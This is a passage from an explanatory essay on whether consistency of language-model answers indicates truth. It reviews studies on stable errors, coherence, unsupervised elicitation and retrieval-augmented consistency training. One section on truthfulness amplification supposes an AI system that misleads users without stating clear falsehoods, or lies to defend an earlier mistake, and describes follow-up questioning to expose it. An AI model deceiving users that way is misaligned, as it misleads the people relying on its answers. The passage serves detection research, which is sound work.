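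Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted errors of this kind. They asked nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, questions about science and trivia. For every wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5, and classed the error as stable if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. As the models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while stable errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Some of the stable errors might have changed if the questions had been reworded, which is a harder test than repeated sampling, so the count probably overstates the number of stable errors in the sense used here.

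They then checked whether existing methods could detect the two kinds of error. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on varying errors but only 0.36–0.54 on stable ones. This gap is partly built into the definition, because an error counts as stable only if the samples agree, which makes the entropy about zero. The other detectors also did worse on stable errors, which is more informative. The best of them, a classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on the models' internal states using an answer key, fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. So stable errors look more like right answers than varying errors do, even in the models' internal states.

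### What a pass is worth

We can work out how much a passed test should raise our confidence. Let a be the share of answers that are right, r the probability that a right answer passes the test, and w the probability that a wrong answer passes. By Bayes' rule,

P(right, given a pass) = a·r / (a·r + (1 − a)·w).

Suppose 80% of a system's answers are right, and right answers pass 95% of the time. (The other 5% fail because the system gets a related question wrong or the judge makes a mistake.) If wrong answers pass half the time, then out of 1,000 answers, 760 right ones and 100 wrong ones pass, so a pass raises our confidence from 80% to 88%. If wrong answers pass 90% of the time, 180 of them pass, and a pass raises our confidence only to 81%. In general, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by r/w, the pass rate of right answers divided by that of wrong ones, which is 1.9 in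 the first case and 1.06 in the second.

Without an answer key, a tester can't estimate r and w to tell these two cases apart, because the test gives only the overall pass rate. That rate is 86% in the first case and 94% in the second, even though a pass is weaker evidence that an answer is right in the second. Failures in the second case are misleading too, since 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones fail, which means two thirds of the answers that trigger a warning are right.

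Real pass rates vary at least this much. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) tested several models on TriviaQA's trivia questions and had each model abstain when its sampled answers disagreed. The pass rates below are approximate because they come from dividing the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of answers that pass |
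|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 51% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 40% | 58.9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 21% | 67.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 14% | 84.4% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 4% | 57.8% | 89.6% |

Gemma-2-9B is very close to the first worked case. A pass is much stronger evidence for Llama-3.1-8B, but that model also withholds about a quarter of its right answers, and Qwen2.5-3B withholds nearly three quarters. All five models are small and date from 2024, but they show that the same test on the same questions can justify very different levels of confidence, and that an answer key is needed to determine the level for each model.

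If the pattern that Tan and colleagues found continues, passing a consistency test will raise our confidence in an answer by less as models improve. Suppose a small model gives stable wrong answers to 10% of questions and varying wrong answers to another 10%. Suppose also that stable errors always pass, varying errors pass one time in five, and right answers pass 95% of the time. A pass then raises our confidence from 80% to 86%. If a larger model makes just as many stable errors but varying errors on only 2% of questions, a pass raises our confidence from 88% to 89%, because the test catches only varying errors and few remain.

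### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have debated for decades whether beliefs gain support from fitting together. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that witnesses who are each unreliable can be convincing together if they independently tell the same story. Suppose two independent witnesses each name the right year for the bridge 30% of the time, and otherwise pick one of 20 wrong years at random. They are both right 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and they pick the same wrong year 2.45% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 / 20). So when they agree, they are right 79% of the time (9 / 11.45), although each alone is usually wrong.

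The example depends on three assumptions:

- **Independence.** If the second witness simply repeats what the first one said, they always agree, and they are right 30% of the time.
- **Some credibility.** If both witnesses pick at random from all 21 years, their agreement is right one time in 21, the same as each of them alone.
- **Scattered errors.** If the only years that anyone would name are 1913 and 1931, two witnesses who are each right 30% of the time will agree on the wrong year 49% of the time. Their agreement is then right only 16% of the time, so it counts against what they say.

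Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, made the idea more precise for reports from independent sources that are not fully reliable. In one of their examples, a scientist runs two independent tests to find the place on the human genome responsible for a disease. If both tests pointed to the same short stretch, we would take the result seriously, because two poor tests would be unlikely to agree on it. In their model, agreement should make us more confident when the sources are more like truth-tellers than like "randomizers". Their measure of coherence gives only a partial ordering, so it can't always rank one set of reports above another.

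In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson went further and argued that even if witnesses are independent and somewhat credible, a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true. One reason is that reports that fit together tightly may also claim more. Two witnesses who both say "11 May 1931" agree more exactly than one who says "1931" and another who says "the 1930s", but the second pair has fewer ways to be wrong. For the same reason, a system can improve its consistency score by giving vaguer answers.

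Two replies to the sceptics seem relevant to language models. First, Lewis needed sources to have only a little initial credibility, and models have that, since they do much better than chance on many kinds of factual question. Second, agreement can itself be evidence of reliability. If we don't know whether our sources are truth-tellers or randomizers, a match on a specific claim should raise our confidence in both the claim and the sources, because randomizers would seldom match.

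I think the second reply fails for a single model, because a model with a stable error is neither a truth-teller nor a randomizer. It gives the same wrong answer every time. Samples from a model are independent draws, but they all come from the same parameters and, in a retrieval-augmented system, often from the same pages. Twenty matching samples therefore resemble one witness answering the same question twenty times. They show with 95% confidence that the model would give this answer at least 86% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Further samples make this estimate more precise but add no new evidence about the bridge.

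Agreement between different models is better evidence of truth than one model's agreement with itself. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. They improved detection by adding a classifier that uses the internal states of a second model as it processes the first model's answer. For Llama3.1-8B's stable errors on science questions, the detection score rose from 0.79 to 0.87. But these results were without retrieval. If both models read the same ten pages about the bridge, their mistakes are no longer independent, and adding a second model may help little.

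### Which errors are stable

How much a consistency test can tell us therefore depends on the mix of errors, which Ganesh and colleagues measured for 16 models on eight sets of questions. They classed a question as stably right or stably wrong if the agreement rate was at least 0.8, and as random if it was lower, even if the model had answered the standard version correctly. They argue that a right answer that depends on the prompt deserves as much caution as a wrong one, since a slightly different prompt could have produced an error.

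On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, most errors were consistent. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but Parks's story is much better known. On the medical questions of Med-HALT, a much larger share of the answers was random. Asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, the same model gave 1, 2, 3 and 4, depending on the order of the options. Wiki-FACTOR, a set of statements based on Wikipedia, fell in between. Accuracy was roughly 25–30% on both TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, but only about 15–20% of the answers were consistently right.

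The contrast between the benchmarks may be partly due to the method. For TruthfulQA, the researchers changed only the order of six example questions that came before the real one. For Med-HALT, they changed the order of the answer options, and for Wiki-FACTOR they paraphrased the text. Reordering the examples is the mildest of these changes, so some TruthfulQA answers may look stable only because the test was too weak to change them. Still, we should expect errors like the Parks example to persist after rewording.

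Inconsistent and consistent errors can both be harmful. When asked about treating a pregnant woman with a suspected infection, Llama3-8B picked different drugs depending on the order of the options, so a doctor who asked it twice might notice a problem. Llama3-8B-Instruct repeatedly picked tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, so asking it twice would falsely reassure the doctor.

A model can be consistent without knowing the answers. On FEVER, where models judge whether claims are true, Bloom-7.1B changed its answer on only 0.6% of questions across 50 versions of the prompt. Its accuracy was 50.03%, so it was probably giving the same verdict to almost every claim. Llama3-8B-Instruct changed its answer on 34% of the questions but was right 82% of the time, so choosing the more consistent model would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

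Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether common warning scores separate right answers from wrong ones, or stable answers from unstable ones. They used four scores:

- **Perplexity** is a measure of how improbable the chosen answer is according to the model.
- **Entropy** is a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options.
- **Surprisal** compares the model's internal representation of the question with its representation of the question and answer together.
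- **SelfCheck** is the probability that the model says yes when asked whether its answer is correct. It borrows the idea of SelfCheckGPT but doesn't use repeated samples.

For each model, they computed the average score of its right answers and of its wrong answers. They used a Wilcoxon test on the 16 pairs of averages to check whether the difference was consistent across models, then did the same for stable and unstable answers. The table gives the p-values, where a low value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

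| Benchmark | Comparison | Perplexity | Entropy | Surprisal | SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | right or wrong | 0.899 | 0.063 | 0.782 | 0.065 |
| | stable or unstable | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.025 | <0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | right or wrong | 0.039 | <0.001 | 0.231 | 0.001 |
| | stable or unstable | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| Med-HALT | right or wrong | <0.001 | 0.404 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
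| | stable or unstable | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.008 | <0.001 |

The researchers conclude that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness", but the table supports a weaker claim. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, the scores separate stable from unstable answers in 11 of 12 cases and right from wrong answers in 6 of 12. The six cases fall where the second premise would lead us to expect. None of the four scores separates right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable, but three of the four do on each of the other two benchmarks, where more of the errors are random.

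These p-values are also fragile. In an appendix, the researchers repeat the analysis with a stability threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.8. The comparison of right and wrong answers doesn't use this threshold, so its p-values shouldn't change, but several do. SelfCheck on Wiki-FACTOR goes from 0.001 to 0.176, for example, and only 4 of the 12 comparisons stay below 0.05. The researchers don't explain the change. They acknowledge that averaging discards information, so the scores may predict errors better than this test shows, and that they tested only fairly basic detectors. The models are also old by now, since the newest are from the Llama 3 family of 2024.

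### Recovering true labels from coherence alone

The tests so far have looked at a handful of answers to one question. Some researchers have instead looked for coherence across hundreds of different questions, with much better results. This is probably the best evidence that coherence can lead to truth.

Burns and colleagues introduced one such method, contrast-consistent search, in 2022. It uses a model's activations, which are the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe how it works. The researcher gives the model each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". From the activations for each version, the researcher subtracts the average over all claims with the same ending, so that the difference between the words "Yes" and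 "No" mostly drops out. The method then looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions of each claim get opposite scores. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of being true that it assigns to the two versions, it minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

on average over all claims. The first term is the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. The second term rules out the trivial solution of assigning 50% to everything. In the original work on ten datasets, this did better than simply asking the model.

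Coherence alone cannot determine which of the method's two groups of statements is the true one, because swapping "true" and "false" in every label would leave the labels exactly as coherent. Canavan and colleagues choose whichever of the two labelings scores better, which they can do only because they have the right answers. Without those answers, a few known facts would usually be enough to settle the choice.

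Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from a set of unlabelled claims and search for the set of true/false labels that best fits together according to a pretrained model (one that has learned to continue text but has had no further training as an assistant). Their score has two parts:

U = α · Σᵢ log P(label i, given all the other labels) − (number of logical inconsistencies),

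where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. But the model could also predict each label easily if all the labels were "true". The second part rules this out with simple constraints, for example that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search goes step by step. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions that result. It keeps the change if the score improves. If the score gets worse, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on. Keeping some worse changes helps the search recover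 from poor early guesses.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels that the search produced. On school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, these models were as accurate as models trained on the correct labels. The researchers suspected the result was too good to be true, so they reran the method on a copy of the data without any labels, and one of them independently replicated the result with another model and different code. When predicting whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, the method was 80% accurate, compared with 60% for human annotators.

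The TruthfulQA result is striking because Ganesh and colleagues found mostly stable errors on that benchmark. A plausible explanation is that a pretrained model has learned both the popular myths and the facts that refute them. When we ask it a single question, it may repeat the myth every time. But when we ask which labelling of many claims makes the most sense as a whole, "true" may be the simplest concept that ties the labels together. If this is right, coherence across many unrelated questions is much better evidence of truth than agreement between rewordings of a single question.

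Truth isn't the only concept that produces coherent labels; "what most people believe" and "what a conservative would say" would too. According to Canavan and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that contrast-consistent search can pick up such features, for example by labelling statements according to whether they agree with a character in the prompt. Wen and colleagues found a related limit when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem has to do with the sun. The method finds whichever concept is prominent in the model, which may not be the one the researcher wants.

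Canavan and colleagues tested how often methods that need no labels, or that learn from labels on much easier questions, identify true answers. In one experiment, they took pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems and modified one solution in each pair at random, for example by adding extra punctuation or a remark that a character agreed with it. In another, they used public statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning, and asked the model about one or the other. Most methods found whichever feature was more prominent, even when the prompt asked for something else. Political leaning was easier to recover than factual accuracy. Combining several predictors, or methods of different types, only partly solved the problem.

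The tests used Llama 3.1 models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, so newer models might do better. They did not include retrieved pages, but those seem to present the same difficulty as the character in the prompt. Whether a claim agrees with the retrieved pages is a feature that a generator can hardly miss, and it gives coherent labels to every claim about the bridge. A search for coherence could therefore pick this feature and label 1913 as true.

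### Follow-up questions that make an error costly

Evans and colleagues propose a method similar to cross-examination, which they call truthfulness amplification. A user who is unsure about an answer asks the system further questions related to it, relying on the system to be at least fairly truthful each time.

The first is to expose deception. A user can ask whether a day of their own research would lead them to a very different view. If an auditing firm regularly publishes verdicts on misleading AI statements, the user can also ask whether the firm would object to the conversation so far. A system that has misled the user without saying anything clearly false must then admit it, state a clear falsehood or refuse to answer. A clear falsehood is easier to detect and penalise, and Evans and colleagues hope that users would find a refusal suspicious.

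The second use is to catch honest mistakes. The user asks several questions that bear on the same fact and checks whether the answers are consistent with the original answer. Evans and colleagues say the system must have an "(at least somewhat) independent" probability of making a mistake on each question, which is the same condition Lewis places on witnesses.

Consistency is weaker evidence of truth when some errors are stable, meaning that no follow-up question exposes them. Suppose that 80% of a system's answers are right, and that each follow-up question has a 30% chance of exposing a wrong answer and a 2% chance of wrongly casting doubt on a right one. If the chances are independent, a wrong answer survives ten questions with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and an answer that passes all ten is right with probability 99%. But if 40% of the wrong answers are stable errors, that probability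 is only 89%. Ten more questions would reduce it to 87%, since they would reject more of the right answers and almost none of the remaining wrong ones.

For their main method, Altinisik and colleagues trained models to answer a question, answer a related verification question without using the first answer, then answer the original question again in light of the second answer. The models were trained to abstain if their two answers to the original question disagreed. The verification questions included rewordings, logical consequences and questions about a different time. Gemma-2-9B answered 22.0% of the trivia questions wrongly without the method, 11.3% with repeated sampling and 9.7% with one version of the method. About 74% of answers were right with either repeated sampling or the new method. Verification questions therefore caught slightly more errors than repetition did, but over two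 fifths of the original errors remained. The training also relied on questions with known answers.

Evans and colleagues also suggest that evaluators could automate the questioning, for example by training a model to ask the follow-up questions. Evaluators could then test whether a system never lies to defend an earlier mistake, which is a weaker but more achievable standard than never being wrong. To meet it, the system would have to give its best guess on each related question, on every topic, and change its mind when it meets contradictory evidence. Such a system can still make mistakes, but they are easier to find because it doesn't bend its other answers to fit them.

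Whether follow-up questions would catch the bridge error depends on which questions the user asks:

- **"How old was the bridge in 1950?"** This would not help, because the system works out the answer from 1913.
- **"Who was mayor when the bridge opened, and when did she take office?"** This could help if the pages name the mayor and the system has learned elsewhere that she took office in 1929. The second fact doesn't depend on the misprint.
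- **"Do any of your sources give a different year?"** This would help most, because a truthful system would have to say that three of its ten pages give 1931. The user would still not know which year was right, but would know that there was something to check.
- **"Would I change my mind if I researched this for a day?"** A system that noticed the three pages might say that it was possible. If it took the seven matching pages as strong evidence, it would say no, and would be honest in saying so.

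If all ten pages gave 1913 and the system had no other information about the mayor or the bridge, none of these questions would reveal the error. The user would have to consult a source the system had not read, such as a newspaper from May 1931.

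## Why the same question gets different answers when the system retrieves

Rewording a question changes only the prompt for a language model on its own, but it can also change which pages a retrieval-augmented system finds. The answers can then differ even if the generator treats both wordings alike, so a tester needs to find out which part of the system caused a disagreement before deciding what it means.

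### Four causes and how to separate them

The wording of a question affects the search query, so "When did the bridge open?" may find a local history page that "What is the bridge's opening year?" misses. The ranking then determines which pages reach the generator. If the system passes on only the top five, a page that drops from fifth place to sixth has no influence on the answer. People also edit, add and delete pages over time. Finally, the generator samples its words at random, so it can give different answers from the same pages. If the model also writes its own search queries, sampling can change those as well.

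A tester can isolate each cause by varying it and holding the others fixed. This requires saved copies of the pages and a temperature of zero in every test except the one that measures the effect of sampling.

| Cause under test | What the tester changes | What the tester holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Nothing: the generator answers several times at its normal temperature | Question, pages and their order |
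| Wording, through the generator | The question that the generator reads | Pages and their order |
| Wording, through the search | The query that the search engine receives | The question that the generator reads, and the collection of pages |
| Ranking | The order of the pages, or how many reach the generator | Question, and the set of pages found |
| Changes to the pages | The date of the saved copies | Question, and the list of web addresses |

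For the last test, the tester reopens the same URLs a month later, because a new search would mix the effects of page edits with those of ranking changes. The experiments below all use fixed collections of documents, so none of them measures the effect of page edits.

Suppose a tester asks many questions in two wordings each. The two wordings fetch the same pages 60% of the time. The answers agree 95% of the time when the pages are the same, and 70% of the time when they are not. Overall agreement is

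0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.57 + 0.28 = 0.85.

A system that always fetched the same pages, but whose generator gave consistent answers only 85% of the time, would get the same score and need a different fix.

The questions whose wordings retrieve different pages may be harder, so the generator might answer them inconsistently even when the pages are the same. A perfectly steady search might therefore not raise agreement to 95%, and retrieval might be responsible for fewer than 10 of the 15 points of disagreement. To check, the tester can give the generator the same pages for both wordings of every question. Suppose agreement then rises to 91%. The first group of questions still contributes 57 points, so the second contributes 34, which means its answers agree 85% of the time (34/40) when the pages are the same. Retrieval is then responsible for 6 of the 15 points, and the generator for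 the other 9.

### How much of the variation comes from the search

Researchers at the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland ran this comparison in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025). They asked Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) each question in five wordings, without random sampling, and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each wording. They measured the overlap between two lists of passages by dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists of five that share two passages have an overlap of 2/8, or 25%. Another language model judged whether the answers agreed.

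| Set of questions | Overlap between lists | Agreement, each wording with its own passages | Agreement, all wordings with the same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| ELI5 | 27.1% | 62.8% | 74.2% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% | 53.2% | 68.2% |

Two wordings of the same question typically shared only two or three of their five retrieved passages. Giving every wording the same passages removed between 25% and 48% of the disagreement, so the generator's sensitivity to wording mattered at least as much as the search. Some of the remaining disagreement may also come from the judge's mistakes.

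The researchers then sorted the Natural Questions items by overlap, which addresses the worry that questions with unstable searches are just harder.

| Overlap between lists | Share of questions | Agreement, own passages | Agreement, same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 31% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.2–0.5 | 45% | 54.0% | 68.4% |
| 0.5–1 | 24% | 64.9% | 69.2% |

Agreement was nearly equal in all three groups with the same passages, but the first group did far worse with its own passages. The first group was therefore not much harder for the generator, and the different passages seem to be the cause, at least here.

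Average accuracy barely reflected this. On TriviaQA, 56% of answers to the original questions matched the answer key exactly, compared with 55% for the reworded ones.

The quality of the rewordings affected these results. The researchers used a language model to write them, and for questions with short answers they gave it the correct answer to keep it from changing the meaning. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 37.0% on the original questions and 36.4% on these rewordings, but 27.4% on rewordings from a model that had not seen the answer. For example, one rewording turned a question about someone's nationality into one about ethnic background. A tester without an answer key may therefore blame the system for disagreements that come from bad rewordings.

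Ganesh and colleagues separately measured how retrieval affects right and wrong answers, using keyword search over Wikipedia and two benchmarks built from it, FEVER and Wiki-FACTOR. They automatically reworded each question ten times and classed it as stably right, stably wrong or random, first without retrieval and then with it. Retrieval moved many questions into the stably right group. It also turned many stable errors into random answers, while a smaller number of questions went the other way. Questions with random answers were much more likely than the rest to have at least one rewording that fetched a different document.

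Accuracy therefore rose, but the remaining errors became less consistent. This partly helps testers, because a consistency test cannot catch an error that the system repeats every time. For example, if a system always answers 1913 from memory but, with retrieval, answers 1931 to one in four wordings of the question, the tester learns that the answer needs checking.

This experiment shows only a correlation between unstable searches and unstable answers. Some of the unchecked rewordings may have changed the meaning of the question, in which case the system should retrieve a different page and give a different answer. The fixed-passage test described above is better evidence of a cause, although it used other questions and a retriever that compares meanings instead of keywords.

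### Training a system to agree with itself

The Capital One and Maryland researchers also developed a training method, Con-RAG, that changes only the generator. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes six wordings of a question, and the retriever fetches passages for each wording separately.
2. The generator writes four answers to each wording, 24 in total.
3. Each answer earns a reward equal to its average similarity to the answers that the generator gave to the other wordings.
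4. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

With n wordings and g answers to each, the reward for answer j to wording i is

rᵢⱼ = (1 / ((n − 1)g)) · Σ_{u≠i} Σₘ sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ),

where oᵢⱼ is the answer itself and sim measures how many words or word pairs two answers share. Each answer has 20 others to compare with, but the researchers usually compared it with only three of them to save computation.

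In the bridge example, suppose 15 of the 20 answers to the other wordings are 1913 and five are 1931. An answer of 1913 then gets a reward of 0.75 and an answer of 1931 gets 0.25, so training pushes the generator towards 1913, the wrong year. For questions with short answers, the researchers counteracted this by also rewarding answers that matched the answer key. For ELI5 and Natural Questions, where answers run to several sentences, they used no key but penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Without such a penalty, a model could get the maximum reward by giving the same empty reply to every question.

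The table shows the results for Llama 3.1. For the first four sets, an answer counts as right if it contains the correct answer anywhere. For the last two, a language model judged whether each answer was right.

| Set of questions | Answer key in training? | Right answers, before and after | Agreement, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | yes | 74% → 83% | 77.8% → 91.3% |
| HotpotQA | yes | 42% → 48% | 62.5% → 73.6% |
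| 2WikiMultiHopQA | yes | 37% → 40% | 65.5% → 77.8% |
| MuSiQue | yes | 12% → 25% | 48.2% → 72.3% |
| ELI5 | no | 74% → 78% | 62.8% → 72.7% |
| Natural Questions | no | 61% → 59% | 53.2% → 59.3% |

Accuracy rose along with agreement in all four cases where training included an answer key. Without a key, it rose by four points on one set and fell by two on the other. Most of these accuracy figures are whole percentages, which suggests each test set had only about 100 questions, so neither change means much. After training on ELI5, the model's agreement on Natural Questions was 3.6 points higher than before, while its accuracy was four points lower.

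In another experiment, training for agreement alone probably taught a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), to give the answer and nothing else, which is useful but doesn't make it more truthful. The researchers trained it on TriviaQA without the answer key. Exact matches with the key rose from 42% to 51.5%, but the share of replies that contained the right answer somewhere rose only from 58% to 59%.

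The researchers expect agreement to improve accuracy because a false answer is unlikely to recur across different wordings and different pages. This assumption fails when many pages copy the same error. They also argue that consistent errors are better than inconsistent ones, which are unpredictable and contradictory. That might make sense for a bank that wants to treat all its customers alike, but inconsistent errors are easier to find. The researchers themselves warn that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative.

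### Using agreement to choose or check an answer

A developer can also use agreement without any training by generating several answers and picking the one that is most consistent across wordings. *CQC-RAG* (Sun, Liu and Shao, 2026) proposes a method that retrieves one pool of documents for the original question and then writes four rewordings. For each of the five versions, a ranking model reorders the pool and passes the top five or ten documents to the generator, Qwen3-8B. Only the ranking differs between versions. The generator must quote the sentence that supports its answer, then answer from that sentence alone.

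A second model, Mistral-7B, then judges each answer and its quotation under all five versions of the question, and gives a probability that the answer is valid. If μ is the average of the five probabilities and Var is their variance, the score is

S = μ − 0.5 · μ · Var,

and the answer with the highest score wins. The idea is that right answers keep a high probability under every wording, while errors that come from irrelevant documents do not.

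The penalty for instability is at most about 0.07, so the method mostly picks the answer with the highest average probability. For example, an answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 has an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.04, so its score is 0.784. An answer with a steady probability of 0.79 would score slightly higher, and one steady at 0.78 would score slightly lower.

With the same generator, exact matches rose from 49.2% under ordinary retrieval to 59.7% on TriviaQA, from 40.7% to 46.9% on PopQA (questions about obscure subjects), and from 12.3% to 32.6% on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA they rose from 12.6% to 52.5%, but a rival method that merges the results of several searches reached 54.7%.

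Agreement seems to explain only a little of this. When Sun and colleagues removed the rule about quoting evidence, exact matches on TriviaQA fell by 15.9 points. When they judged each answer only under its own wording, exact matches fell by 0.8 points on TriviaQA and 1.5 on MuSiQue. In a second, very similar comparison, judging under all the wordings added 1.4 and 6.1 points respectively, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Using more rewordings did not help much either. Exact matches on TriviaQA were 60.3% with two and 59.3% with ten. The experiments measure accuracy but not how often the whole system gives the same answer to a reworded question, so we can't tell whether agreement rose as well.

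A developer can check whether an answer is consistent with the retrieved pages instead of comparing answers with each other. Shen (2026) tested this in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* on 5,767 answers that six models had written from retrieved passages. Human annotators had marked any unsupported parts of the answers. Shen's method turns each passage and each sentence of the answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then links any two whose similarity is at least 0.4. An answer scores highly if most of its sentences are linked to passages.

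For the three Llama 2 models, supported answers scored slightly higher than answers with unsupported parts, as expected. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, the answers with unsupported parts scored higher. Shen suggests that these models produce unsupported claims that closely resemble the passages. For example, GPT-4 added an unsupported step to instructions for cleaning a laptop keyboard, and the answer still got the maximum score because its phrasing was close to the source.

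This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a difference between model families is weak. GPT-4 wrote 146 of the answers in the test set, and only about 4% of its answers had unsupported parts, so its result probably depends on about six answers. The pattern also depends on the similarity threshold. At 0.6 or 0.7 instead of 0.4, supported answers scored higher for all six models. Shen prefers 0.4 because the split between models is clearest there, which is a good reason only if the split is real.

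Across all the models, the method gave a random unsupported answer a worse score than a random supported one 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It only checks finished answers, so it doesn't make them more accurate. It also can't detect a false answer that is supported, such as 1913 for the bridge.

### When an answer should change

Answers should change when the facts or the evidence change, but not because of something that has no bearing on the truth, such as chance or the phrasing of the question. A system whose answers never changed would be worse than one whose answers vary, because it would, for instance, still name PayPal's former chief executive when asked who runs the company.

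Sometimes the generator responds properly to its evidence but the system as a whole is still at fault. Suppose one wording of a question about the bridge fetches pages that give 1931, another fetches pages that give 1913, and the system follows its pages each time. Its answer then depends on the wording, which has no bearing on the facts about the bridge.

A system's certainty should also change with the evidence. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms that relate a model's uncertainty about its answer without retrieved pages to its uncertainty about its answer after reading them.

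| Answer after retrieval | What the pages do | What should happen to uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Support the answer | It falls |
| Same as before | Contradict the answer | It rises |
| Same as before | Have nothing to do with the question | It stays about the same |
| New answer | Support the new answer and contradict the old one | It is lower than it was for the old answer |
| New answer | Support the old answer and contradict the new one | It is higher than it was for the old answer |

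The axioms assume that the pages are correct and don't contradict one another. The last two axioms depend heavily on the pages being correct, because Soudani and colleagues derive them from the principle that a false answer should come with more uncertainty than a true one.

They tested seven measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. None satisfied all five axioms. Most strikingly, almost any text made the models look more certain. With Llama 2 on PopQA, average semantic entropy was 4.86 without pages, 4.37 with irrelevant pages and 3.19 with the right page. (The researchers calculated it from the model's own probabilities, so these values are on a different scale from the earlier examples.)

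Pages that contradicted an answer did not have the right effect on uncertainty either. Soudani and colleagues assumed that the pages were right, so they counted every wrong answer as contradicted by the pages. For wrong answers that Llama 2 kept after a keyword search, average semantic entropy should have risen, but it fell from 4.16 to 3.55. A developer who uses semantic entropy as a warning score could therefore get fewer warnings after adding retrieval, even for answers that the pages contradict.

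The researchers propose a correction that multiplies the uncertainty after retrieval by 1.20 − α, where

α = 0.05 · (similarity of the two answers) + 0.05 · (support for the old answer) + 0.90 · (support for the new answer),

and each term in brackets runs from 0 to 1. If the answer stays the same and the pages fully support it, α = 1 and the uncertainty falls to a fifth. If the answer stays the same and has no support, α = 0.05 and the uncertainty rises by 15%. With one way of measuring support, the probability that semantic entropy ranks a wrong answer on PopQA as more uncertain than a right one rose from 0.64 to 0.72. But when the model kept a wrong answer, uncertainty still rose only 32% of the time, the same as before the correction.

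The bridge example breaks both assumptions, since seven pages are wrong and three contradict them. If a checking model classifies the pages as supporting 1913, the correction cuts the system's uncertainty about that false answer by up to four fifths. The axioms therefore don't settle how a system should answer when its pages disagree.

A test that rewards identical answers can penalise a system for updating correctly. Suppose a tester asks for the opening year in four wordings on Monday, when seven of ten pages give 1913, and again on Friday, after the owners of five of those pages have corrected the error and eight pages give 1931. System A answers 1913 four times on Monday and 1931 four times on Friday. System B answers 1913 all eight times. Of the 28 possible pairs of A's answers, 12 match, so its agreement rate is 0.43, while B's is 1.00. If the tester scores each day separately, both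 systems get 1.00, and comparing their answers across the two days shows that only A responded to the correction.

The methods described above carry a similar risk. Con-RAG raised agreement most, from 41.5% to 55.2%, on the Natural Questions items whose wordings fetched the most different passages, so the generator's answers to those items came to depend less on which passages it received. That is an improvement if the passages differ only in irrelevant ways, but a fault if one wording has found a corrected page, and the agreement rate is the same in both cases. In CQC-RAG, the judging model sees only the answer and the sentence quoted to support it, so the answer's probability can't fall when another page contradicts that sentence, although the second axiom says that certainty should fall.

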